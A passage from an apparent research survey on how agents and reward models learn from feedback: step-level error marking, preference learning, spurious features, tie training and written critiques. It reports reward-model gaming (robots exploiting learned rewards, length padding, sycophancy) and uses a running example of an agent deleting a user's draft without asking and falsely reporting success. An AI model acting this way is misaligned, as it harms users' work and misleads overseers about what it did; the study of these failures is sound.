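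A diagnosis does not show how serious an error is, so the researchers estimate a weight for each type of error. They compare successful and failed runs at the same task and give higher weights to the types that are more common in the failures. Each run's total penalty is limited, and they divide it among the diagnosed steps in proportion to their weights. If deleting without asking had a weight of 1, and misreading a date and making a false report each had a weight of 0.5, then step 7 of the disk-space run would receive half of the penalty, steps 4 and 12 would receive a quarter each, and the attempt to restore the draft would receive none.

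Another language model, which did not see the penalties, picked out the decisive error in 300 failed runs at simulated household tasks. FAULT's heaviest penalty fell on that step in 82 runs (27%). GiGPO, a method that compares runs passing through the same situation, put its heaviest penalty there in 21 (7%), and usually placed it several steps too late. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

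The table compares the three methods, each starting from the agent that had learned to write diagnoses. Household tasks and questions are scored by success, and shopping by how well the purchase matched the request.

| Task | Most steps allowed | GRPO | GiGPO | FAULT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 30 | 71.6 | 80.6 | 91.0 |
| Online shopping | 15 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| Questions that need a search | 4 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 43.8 |

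The marks helped more on longer tasks. In a run of at most four steps, a penalty for the outcome already falls close to the error. This pattern fits the theory that an outcome is less informative about a step the further that step is from the end, but three tasks that differ in many other ways are weak evidence. Learning to write diagnoses also helped by itself, raising GRPO's score on the household tasks from 49.3% to 71.6% before anyone used a diagnosis to assign a penalty.

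In an earlier version, Zhu and colleagues spread the penalty for diagnosed errors over the whole run, and the household score was 77.6%. That version differed in other ways too, so the 13-point gap between the versions does not measure the benefit of placing the penalty correctly.

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, come closer to isolating the effect of marking the step. A judge checks each run against a list of criteria and names the steps responsible for each pass or failure. The researchers trained agents on these verdicts with and without the step information. When the judge wrote new criteria in response to what the agent was doing, adding the steps raised average success from 53.3% to 55.7%. With a fixed list of criteria, average success went from 52.7% to 52.0%. Knowing where a criterion failed may not help if the criteria miss the agent's real mistakes.

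### Do imprecise marks still help?

Marking steps precisely by hand takes a lot of work. Lightman and colleagues collected more than a million step labels on about 100,000 solutions, and used about 800,000 of them. They hired only labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of trial questions. Concentrating on wrong solutions that looked convincing made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. Marking steps with a model takes much less work. Liu and colleagues' small process reward model added only about a tenth to the time GRPO took, but it needs numbered steps.

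Models often mark the wrong place, but their marks have usually helped more than having none. Gemma's marks were on average almost four sentences away from the experts', yet Cliff with Gemma as its teacher beat GRPO in all four settings, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. When FAULT's agent began training, it could place the main error to within two steps only 48% of the time.

One reason is that a penalty from the first mistake onwards can tolerate a lot of error in where the mark is placed. If a twelve-step run first goes wrong at step 7, GRPO penalizes six sound steps before the mistake. A mark at step 5 reduces that to two. Even a mark at step 1 is hardly worse than no mark, because it only brings back the uniform penalty. Late marks are more harmful because they miss the mistake itself. With a mark at step 9, the mistake gets only a small penalty under Cliff and could get a reward under Liu and colleagues'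 method. Per-step pairs lack this tolerance, because a pair at the wrong step teaches the model nothing about the fault and may discourage a good action. They therefore benefit more from a check like the one Li and colleagues used.

Marks can do harm when the marker is wrong about what is correct. When Han and colleagues let the teachers judge every problem, including those they had solved incorrectly, training with the two weaker teachers' marks still improved on GRPO for one of the small models. For the other, Qwen's marks made no difference and Gemma's lowered accuracy in mathematics from 49.8% to 48.3%. Setlur and colleagues warn of a similar danger with estimated advantages. If an irrelevant step seems useful because the model often reaches the right answer after it, training makes the step more common, and its next estimated advantage will be even higher.

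Better marking does not help when no single step is at fault. If an agent deletes both a draft and a photo album without asking, Li and colleagues' test would usually discard both steps, unless replacing one deletion also leads the agent to keep the other file. Cliff would penalize both deletions and everything after them. FAULT can mark each deletion separately, but it adds up the penalties for individual errors and has no extra penalty for a combination that is worse than its parts. When an agent fails by giving up, as many of Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service agents did, a better action could have saved the run at almost any point, so many steps would pass Li and colleagues' test although none of them was a mistake.

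## What is learned when a rejected answer differs from the chosen one in many ways?

After a reviewer marks step 7 of the disk-space run, an engineer knows where the fault is but still has to work out what made the step wrong. Preference pairs usually leave even more possibilities open. The chosen answer may be more accurate than the rejected one, but also longer, politer and better laid out, and the engineer can't tell from the annotator's choice which difference decided it.

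### How a choice becomes a score

Most reward models learn from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. (DPO uses the same formula, with a ratio of probabilities in place of the score.)

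Suppose a very simple reward model adds up two features, quality and length, each multiplied by a weight. After each pair, training changes each weight by

learning rate × (1 − predicted probability of the choice) × (feature in chosen answer − feature in rejected answer)

If the weights on quality and length both start at zero, the predicted probability is 0.5. When the chosen answer is one unit better and one unit longer, a learning rate of 0.1 raises both weights by 0.05. The two features share the credit, and a feature that already predicts the choices leaves less for the other to gain, as under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The weights move apart only when the better answer is shorter, because that pair raises the weight on quality and lowers the weight on length.

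Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, calculated how rare these pairs become when two qualities tend to occur together. They took the difference between the two answers in each quality and assumed that these differences are normally distributed with correlation ρ. The two qualities then favour opposite answers in this fraction of pairs:

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

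If the two qualities are uncorrelated, different answers win on them in 50% of pairs. With a correlation ρ of 0.9, arcsin(ρ) is 1.12 radians, and that fraction falls to 0.5 − 1.12/π, or about 14%. In the other 86% of pairs, the same answer wins on both qualities, so a learner that gives all its weight to either one will still predict the choice correctly.

To measure the effect, they used answers that already had ratings for truthfulness and for following instructions. A formula chose the better answer in each pair, giving truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following the rest. They trained reward models on 15,000 pairs at each of four levels of correlation:

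| Correlation | Pairs in which the qualities conflict, by the formula | Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind | Accuracy on pairs in which the qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rises, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind hardly changes, so an engineer who tests only on such pairs gets little warning. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so about 28% of pairs would show a conflict.

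Confounding can also come from the annotators. Medical experts tend to ask specialized questions and to prefer detailed, technical answers, so a reward model can't easily separate the effect of the question from the effect of the person. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated two groups of annotators, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each group judged only its own type of prompt, the reward models correctly predicted a group's judgments on the other group's prompts less than 55% of the time. Their accuracy improved when the training data mixed the prompts between the groups.

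### Reward models that learned the wrong feature

Causal confusion occurs when a learner relies on a feature that merely accompanies the real reason. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on about 52,000 preference pairs per task, then trained one robot to maximize the learned reward and another to maximize the true one.

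| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Robot's success, learned reward | Robot's success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model therefore learned to reward movement towards the back of the head instead of closeness to the mouth, and the robot carried the spoon past the person's face. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model's input included joint speeds, which had no bearing on success, and the robot did much better when the researchers removed such measurements.

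The preferences came from the true reward, so annotators' mistakes can't explain these failures. The reward models passed their tests because the test pairs contained the same correlations as the training pairs. Optimising the robots for high scores then produced behaviour that was absent from the training pairs.

In language models, the best-known case is length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, compared answers of similar length from before and after reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, training raised the average reward by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so almost all of the improvement came from writing more. On two other datasets, 27% and 53% of the gain remained among answers of similar length.

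Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers for being closer to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the learned reward. The similar scores are weaker evidence that length explains the improvement than they seem, because the rule increased the average answer only from 100 to 118 tokens, while the learned reward increased it to 230. Something besides length must have improved the answers. They suspect that a penalty for straying too far from the original model kept training from padding the answers with repetition.

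More direct evidence came from balancing the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little besides a preference for longer answers.

Newer studies test reward models by changing one feature at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares answers that differ mainly in one feature, such as the amount of jargon, and checks whether the reward model gives the higher score to the answer most human judges prefer. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the chosen answer to remove its distinctive formatting, tone or wordiness while preserving its content. If the reward model then scores the rejected answer higher, its original ranking depended on those surface features.

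*One Bias After Another* (2026) found statistically significant sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user, in all five reward models it tested, although the four newer models did much better than the older one. But sycophancy need not come from blaming or crediting the wrong feature. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between answers according to the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, yet a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. If Gemma tended to prefer agreement, the reward model described its choices correctly, and the mistake was in Gemma's labels.

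Removing the influence of a feature such as length altogether can also go wrong, because people sometimes want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an experiment by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. The paper's main warning is that once an engineer has fixed one bias, the pressure to raise reward will push the model toward others.

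### Why more of the same data may not help

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat their problem as a shortage of informative pairs, which enough data would eventually fix. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove that under a simplified form of DPO, a learner can still rely partly on an irrelevant feature however much data it has. The two results differ because of what the irrelevant feature predicts.

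Suppose that the differences in quality and in length both have a typical size of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Let m_q and m_l be the chosen answer's average lead in quality and in length. With only these two features, the formula from Moya and colleagues gives weights proportional to

quality: (m_q − ρm_l) / (1 − ρ²)

length: (m_l − ρm_q) / (1 − ρ²)

If ρ is 0.6 and the chosen answer leads by 0.5 in quality, it should also lead by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 in length, merely because better answers tend to be longer. If its lead in length is 0.3, the learner correctly gives length zero weight. But if the lead is 0.4, length predicts the choice better than its connection with quality can explain, and the weights are 0.41 for quality and 0.16 for length. More pairs of the same kind only make the estimates of the average leads more precise.

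The extra 0.1 could arise because annotators sometimes use length as a shortcut, or because the model measures quality imperfectly and length supplies some of the missing information. Either way, the weight on length causes mistakes only when the relationship between length and quality changes, for example when users start asking questions that have short answers.

### Ties that differ only in what should not matter

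As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in an irrelevant feature, and picking the winner of each at random. A learner that relies on length will make confident predictions about these ties and be wrong half the time, so training reduces its reliance on length. If the engineer in the example above adds as many ties as there are ordinary pairs, and lengths differ as much in the ties as in the ordinary pairs, the weight on length falls from 0.16 to 0.06 and the weight on quality rises from 0.41 to 0.46.

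One experiment tested ties on a language model that compared hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while irrelevant features such as the building's age and lobby size tended to go with better hotels. Ordinary DPO was 92.3% accurate on new pairs where that pattern held, but only 64.2% accurate where it was reversed. With ties, accuracy was 92.4% on the ordinary pairs and 86.7% on the reversed ones.

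Some ties are much more useful for training than others. If the model already gives both answers the same score, training on the tie changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore trained a model on ordinary pairs first, then picked the ties on which its scores differed most. Choosing ties this way requires only running the model on each one. In a version of the hotel task with the correlations reversed, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen this way and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In another task, the safe answer in each training pair usually had more emojis than the unsafe one. When the safe answer usually had fewer, accuracy was 68.4% with the chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones. The advantage shrinks as the engineer uses more of the available ties.

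In both papers the researchers knew which features were irrelevant because they had designed the tasks. In a discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the method, a reader pointed out that engineers can match answers only on the quality they can measure. The reply was that ties indeed could not take a model beyond that measure, but would still reduce its reliance on cruder signs of quality. For the disk-space agent, a useful tie would pair two runs that both ask before deleting a file, one with a long final report and the other with a short one. An engineer who thought of asking as mere politeness might instead tie a run that asks with one that doesn't, and so mistakenly teach the agent that asking makes no difference.

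### Changing one property at a time

Ties show a learner what to ignore but not what to value. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines ties with minimal revisions in a method called Crome. A language model first lists the properties that should determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these properties better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The original and the revision form a preference pair. In the disk-space example, the engineer might create a near miss by taking a run in which the agent asks about the draft and removing only the question.

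Revising an answer rarely changes only one feature. Making an answer clearer often makes it longer, so a learner could still reward length instead of clarity. To counter this, Srivastava and colleagues pair the same two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer helps with the new question, but one is still longer, so the learner has to stop rewarding length for its own sake. The engineer doesn't need to know in advance which irrelevant features changed.

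The table shows how often a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B chose the better of two answers on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. RRM, an earlier method, adds neutral pairs but does not revise single properties.

| Training | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| RRM | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
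| Crome | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 |

Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's in all six combinations of three base models and two kinds of reward model, but Crome did slightly worse on ordinary chat in five of them. It also did better than RRM on most of the 23 transformations in reWordBench, which rewrites the test questions and answers without changing their meaning.

Both parts of the method seem to matter. Every version with ties did better than one that used only the single-property revisions. The researchers also tried making ties by paraphrasing an answer, but warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from ties made by rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping its own style.

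Crome still depends on the language model's list of properties. If the list omits asking before a deletion, no revision will isolate that property. But a weaker model can do the rewriting. Crome averaged 85.2% on RewardBench with Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 82.5% for RRM.

### Using the annotator's reason

An annotator can also name the property that mattered. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use such reasons to separate the relevant part of a robot's behaviour from the rest. Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each trajectory as a list of numbers, φ. A language model turns the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into another list, ψ, which defines a direction. The part of φ that lies along this direction is

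φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ

For example, if φ is (3, 4) and the reason points along the first axis, the part that matches the reason is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). Training requires the matching part alone to explain the annotator's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remainders of the two trajectories to contribute equally to the reward, so that they can't affect the choice.

This was tested with simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it somewhere. The colours were then swapped. An ordinary reward model trained on the picking task chose the right trajectory in 54% of the swapped pairs, and one trained on both tasks did so in 60%. The strict version of ReCouPLe reached 82%, and still reached 78% when only a quarter of the training pairs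 came with a reason.

The opposite colours in the two tasks probably helped separate size from colour. The language model had no information about what a large cube looks like to the robot, and training could have placed colour along the direction for "larger". But both tasks shared the same reason, so colour could not explain the choices in both. If the larger cube had been red in every task, the reason alone might not have been enough.

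The strict version suits cases where one reason explains nearly every choice. When the researchers varied the reasons and made the background colour misleading, a looser version did better. It requires only that the part matching the reason count for more than the rest. On a pushing task with the backgrounds swapped, the looser version was right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for the strict version and 23% for an ordinary reward model. A program wrote all the reasons from the true reward, so they were more reliable than people's reasons are likely to be. The gains were also uneven. With four cube tasks instead of two, the strict version did slightly worse on the pulling task than ordinary training on all four.

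### The cost of near-identical pairs

Pairs that differ in only one way make it easier to identify the property at fault, but training a model directly on them can cause problems. DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, but both probabilities can fall in the process, in which case some other answer must become more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that the answer that becomes more likely can be the opposite of the one the annotator chose.

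In one experiment, they trained small models to answer "No" rather than "Never" to a single question. In the model OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model places words on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. The difference between the chosen and rejected words is −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5, so training moves the model towards agreement. Each word's score changes by its position times 0.5:

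| Word | Position | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | +0.5 |
| No (chosen) | −1 | −0.5 |
| Never (rejected) | −1.5 | −0.75 |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the training required, but "Yes" has gained on both.

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. The models already refused most of these requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Similarly, if both of the disk-space agent's runs in a pair ask about the draft and the annotator only prefers one wording of the question, training might make the agent more likely to delete the draft without asking.

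Similarity between the models' internal representations of the two answers predicted the problem, but similar wording did not. The researchers measured this by adding up the representations at each token of an answer and comparing the two totals. When they kept only the 5% of pairs that were least similar by a length-adjusted version of this measure, training no longer reduced refusals. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the chosen answer also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

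This doesn't rule out near misses. Pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer tended to be less similar in the model's internal representations than pairs of two refusals, so a small change that makes an acceptable answer unacceptable may be safe to train on. Reward models can also learn from near misses without this problem, because they only score answers and have no probability to shift to a third one. An engineer who uses near misses with DPO should check whether the chosen answer becomes more likely, since the probability gap between the two answers can grow even when it doesn't.

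## What can a stated reason do that a label cannot?

In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, annotators' reasons helped robots value the right property, but the experiments don't show how many reasons a learner needs. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, proved a limit for a very simple kind of reason, a single feature that separates two cases.

In their example, a learner sorts animals into mammals, birds, fish and so on. Given a seahorse, it predicts "mammal" and gives a horse as the most similar animal it has seen. The teacher replies that a seahorse is a fish and gives living in water as a feature that separates it from the horse. This feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. It doesn't separate all fish from all mammals, since some mammals live in water too.

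A reviewer could correct the disk-space agent in the same way. Suppose the learner judges single actions and has already seen the reviewer accept emptying a cache. It predicts that deleting the draft at step 7 is also acceptable, because the two actions are similar. The reviewer replies that the deletion is unacceptable because the user made the draft, unlike the cache. This reply identifies one relevant feature, which the label "bad" could not do because it fitted thousands of rules.

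### Building rules from corrections

The learner keeps a list of past cases, each with a label and a rule for recognising similar cases. It also keeps the first case it ever saw as a default. A new case leads to one of two corrections if the learner gets it wrong:

- **The case matches a rule on the list.** The learner predicts that rule's label. If this is wrong, the teacher names a feature that the new case has and the old one lacks, and the learner narrows the rule to exclude cases with that feature.
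- **The case matches no rule.** The learner predicts the default label. If this is wrong, the learner adds the new case to the list. Its rule is the feature that separates it from the default case.

Suppose emptying the cache is the default case. After the correction at step 7, the learner adds the draft to its list with the rule "unacceptable if the user made it". In another run, the agent asks before deleting some old photos, and the user agrees. The learner wrongly rejects this deletion because it matches the rule. The reviewer replies that this time the agent asked, and the learner narrows the rule to "unacceptable if the user made it and the agent did not ask". Learning the same rule from labels took four well-chosen examples, one of them found by luck.

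### Why the number of features does not matter

The proof assumes that all cases fall into m groups, and the learner doesn't know the groups. Every case in a group has the same label. If two groups have different labels, some feature is present in every case in one group and absent from every case in the other. The deletions above form three groups: deletions of things the user did not make, deletions of the user's work after asking, and deletions of the user's work without asking.

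Under these assumptions, the learner makes at most m² mistakes:

1. Every rule covers the whole group of the case it came from, because the teacher's features hold for whole groups.
2. The list therefore never has two rules for one group. The learner adds a case only if it matches no rule, and a case from a group already on the list would match. So there are at most m rules.
3. Each rule starts with one feature. Every later correction adds a feature that shuts out another whole group, which can happen at most m − 1 times. So a rule has at most m features.
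4. Each mistake adds exactly one feature to the list, and the list can hold at most m × m of them.

With three groups the limit is nine mistakes, and the learner above made two. The limit does not depend on the total number of available features, which can be twelve or infinite. If the teacher uses only f different features, the limit falls to f × m. For ten groups and four features, that is 40 mistakes instead of 100.

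No learner can do much better in the worst case. Dasgupta and colleagues constructed a sequence of cases on which their learner makes at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 mistakes, or 36 for ten groups. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, then proved that the number of mistakes must grow with m² for every learner. In their construction, a coin toss for each pair of groups decides which of two features separates them. A correction reveals the result for only one of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

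### Fourteen mistakes on 101 animals

Dasgupta and colleagues tried the method on a standard collection of 101 animals in seven classes, described by 21 yes/no features. In the run they report, the first animal was a frog, so the default label was "amphibian". The learner made 14 mistakes before its rules settled. Four of them were:

| Animal | Prediction | Correction | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
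| Sea snake | Fish, like the herring | Reptile, because it has no fins | The herring's rule now requires fins |
| Termite | Other, like the worm | Insect, because it has six legs | The worm's rule now excludes six legs |
| Sea snake again | Amphibian, like the frog | Reptile, because it has a tail | New rule: reptile if it has a tail |
| Newt | Reptile, like the sea snake | Amphibian, because it has legs | The sea snake's rule now excludes animals with legs |

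The sea snake needed two corrections because the learner used the first only to narrow its rule for fish. The final list had eight rules containing 14 features, one for each mistake. Some rules make sense only in order. "Insect if it is not aquatic" works because earlier rules dealt with mammals, birds and land reptiles.

The teacher chose at random among the features that separated the two animals, and a person might have chosen better ones. The experiment illustrates the method but is weak evidence of its value. It was a single run on a small collection, and it neither tested the rules on new animals nor compared the learner with one that saw only labels.

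### Learning the same rules from labels

A learner can find a rule that joins features with "and" from labels alone, but the number of examples it needs depends on the number of features. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives a standard formula. If a learner finds a rule that fits

(1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

random labelled examples, then with probability 1 − δ the rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. N is the number of possible rules. Each of n features can be required, forbidden or ignored, so N is 3ⁿ. For 95% accuracy with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 320 examples for twelve features and 22,000 for a thousand.

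Dasgupta and colleagues have a version of their method for yes/no labels. If a rule has *a* alternatives, each combining *b* features, the learner makes at most a(b + 1) mistakes. The rule "the user made it and the agent did not ask" has one alternative with two features, so the learner makes at most three mistakes, even with a thousand features to choose from. The reviewer therefore has to give at most three reasons. That number is not directly comparable with 22,000 examples, because the learner may see many cases between its mistakes.

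The difference is greater for rules with many alternatives, such as "an action is bad if it destroys a user's work without asking, or if it reports success after a failure, or …". A moderate number of labelled examples is enough to determine such a rule, but the learner still has to find a rule that fits them. The fastest method Servedio lists takes computing time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of features. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, give evidence that no fast method exists. They prove that a fast method could also be used to show quickly that certain random logic puzzles have no solution, which researchers had been unable to do in about fifty years of work. With reasons, the learner makes at most 80 mistakes on a rule with 20 alternatives of three features each, and needs little computation, because the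 reviewer names the features.

Even with unlimited computing power, a learner given only labels cannot always match one given reasons. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, describe a task in which one feature out of infinitely many decides the label. The learner starts with an accepted case that has none of the features and a rejected case that has all of them. It predicts that every new case is acceptable, like the one with no features, until it makes a mistake. The teacher then names the deciding feature, and the learner makes no more mistakes. With labels alone, there is no limit on the number of mistakes, because each new case can split the remaining candidate features into two infinite groups, and either label rules out only one of them.

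An engineer can also escape some of these limits by choosing the examples, as Winston did with near misses. If an accepted and a rejected run differ in a thousand features, switching half of them at a time can isolate one that matters in about ten tests. Servedio notes that such a search quickly learns any rule that depends on only a few features, while no known method that uses random labelled examples is much faster than trying every small set of features. But someone has to build and label each altered run, whereas a reviewer who knows the reason can simply state it.

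Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, find a similar gap in tasks like the combination lock, where every step has to be right. They measure difficulty by, roughly, how many attempts can still teach the learner something new. For twelve steps with ten options each, that number is on the order of a trillion when the feedback is one right-or-wrong verdict on the whole attempt. It falls to about 120 if the feedback gives the position of the first wrong step, and to about 12 if it also gives the correct step.

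### What the teacher has to get right

The guarantee holds only if the named feature separates the whole groups, and a feature can separate two cases without separating the groups they belong to. Suppose the reviewer explains the fault at step 7 by saying that the draft was a text document. That does distinguish the draft from the cache, but a learner who relied on it would wrongly reject deleting a program's old text log and wrongly accept deleting a photo album.

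The theorem can still apply if the reviewer consistently treats text documents and photos as separate groups, but this makes m larger and so leads to more mistakes. In the extreme, every case is its own group, and the limit is no longer useful for new cases. A reviewer whose rule works like a flowchart of yes/no questions avoids this problem. The cases that reach each endpoint form a group, and the question where two paths split is the feature that separates their groups.

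The learner must also be able to tell whether a new case has the named feature. This is easy with a table of animals, but an agent may not know whether a user or a program made a file.

### When the reason is wrong

The original algorithm never removes a feature from a rule, so one bad reason has lasting effects. Suppose the reviewer says that deleting the photos was acceptable because they were over a year old, when the real reason was that the agent asked. The learner's rule becomes "unacceptable if the user made it and it is no more than a year old". If the agent later deletes a two-year-old thesis without asking, the learner accepts the deletion. The learner then needs a second rule for the thesis and another correction to learn that asking matters.

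Treating the error as a genuine exception can raise the m² limit far more. Dasgupta and Sabato consider a teacher who accepts every case except one, which has none of the d available features. Two cases that each have a single, different feature can't share a group, because no one feature separates both from the exception. One group therefore becomes at least d + 1 groups. With twelve features, the m² limit rises from 1 to at least 169, and with unlimited features there is no limit.

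They allow for up to k wrong replies by having the learner narrow a rule only after the same feature has appeared in more corrections than errors alone could explain. Sabato (2022) found a simpler and better method in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*. The learner narrows rules immediately but deletes any rule that reaches m features, since a sound rule never needs more than m − 1. This limits mistakes to m(m − 1) + mk. With ten groups and five wrong replies that all name the same feature, the limit is 140, compared with 915 for the earlier method.

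Each wrong reply can still lead to as many as m further mistakes. If every group has its own label, another of Sabato's methods reduces that number to about six, because the correct label shows which rule needs repair. This doesn't help when a reviewer labels actions only good or bad, since many groups then share each label.

Bar Oz and colleagues studied learning without the assumption about groups. Suppose the best learner makes at most d mistakes when the teacher is always consistent. If it makes more, at least one reply must have been wrong, so it can discard what it has learned and start again. With k wrong replies, this gives at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes. For some kinds of teacher, no learner can guarantee fewer than (k + 1)d − k − 2. If d is 10 and k is 5, these limits are 65 and 53.

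The teacher in this worst case gives reasons that work like pieces of a code. Any d pieces about the same past case reveal the rule, and fewer reveal nothing. If that past case had the wrong label, its pieces are worthless, but the learner can't find this out until it has made d mistakes. Wrong labels do less damage to a learner that uses only labels, because k of them add roughly k mistakes plus a term that grows with √k. Reasons can therefore make learning far faster but also make wrong labels more harmful, although few real reviewers would be as unhelpful as this teacher.

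### Highlighting the evidence

Annotators more often give reasons by highlighting the words that support a label, such as "filibuster" in an article about politics. These highlights, known as rationales, mark evidence without comparing the text with anything else. They also can't mark an omission, so an annotator could highlight the deletion command at step 7 but not the question that the agent never asked.

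Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, tested highlights on film reviews that annotators had labelled positive or negative. One method trained a model to predict both the label and the highlights. Another trained it to find the important words and then classify the review from those words alone. The results for the language model ELECTRA, in percent correct, were:

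| Test texts | Labels only | Predicting labels and highlights | Classifying from selected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| Tweets | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |

Highlights didn't help ELECTRA with new film reviews, but they helped considerably with other kinds of review, where words that merely tended to accompany praise or criticism of films were less reliable clues. With the first method, highlights on a quarter of the training reviews helped about as much as highlights on all of them.

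The same methods brought no clear benefit when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Annotators highlighted 80% of the vocabulary at least once in this task, compared with 21% for film reviews. "Amazing" is nearly always praise in a film review, but a word that supports "follows" in one pair of sentences can support "contradicts" in another. Similarly, the word "delete" in an agent's log doesn't reliably indicate a fault, because most deletions are harmless.

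Annotators also disagree about which words matter. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) merges their highlights by keeping each word that at least half of them marked. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) argues that merging hides reasonable differences over both the label and the evidence for it. Features that separate two cases pose a similar problem, because the guarantees assume that the reasons come from one consistent way of grouping the cases, and two reviewers may each be consistent but group them differently.

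## Do written critiques correct the right fault?

The guarantees for stated reasons assume a learner that applies each reason exactly as the teacher meant it. A language model has to interpret a critique written in ordinary prose and then change its behavior. If the reviewer of the disk-space run writes "you deleted the user's draft at step 7 without asking", the model might start asking before it deletes things, or it might only write a more apologetic report. The outcome depends partly on how the critique reaches the model.

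### Four routes from a critique to a model

The simplest way to use a critique is to show it to the model when it tries again. In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent that fails a task writes a short account of what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt, with no change to the model's parameters. Success rose by 22 percentage points on simulated household tasks, and by less on questions that need several documents and on Python programming. The agent often had only a pass-or-fail verdict, so nobody had checked its explanation of the failure.

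A second route trains the model on a corrected answer, so that it no longer needs the critique. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. A critic comments on the answer.
3. The model reads the prompt, its answer and the comment, and writes a revision.
4. Training makes good revisions more likely in response to the original prompt alone.

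An earlier method, *Re-ReST* (2024), trained a separate model to revise an agent's outputs and then trained the agent on the revised outputs. Both methods reinforce everything in a good revision. If the revised disk-space run adds a question about the draft but also drops the folder measurements, the agent learns both changes.

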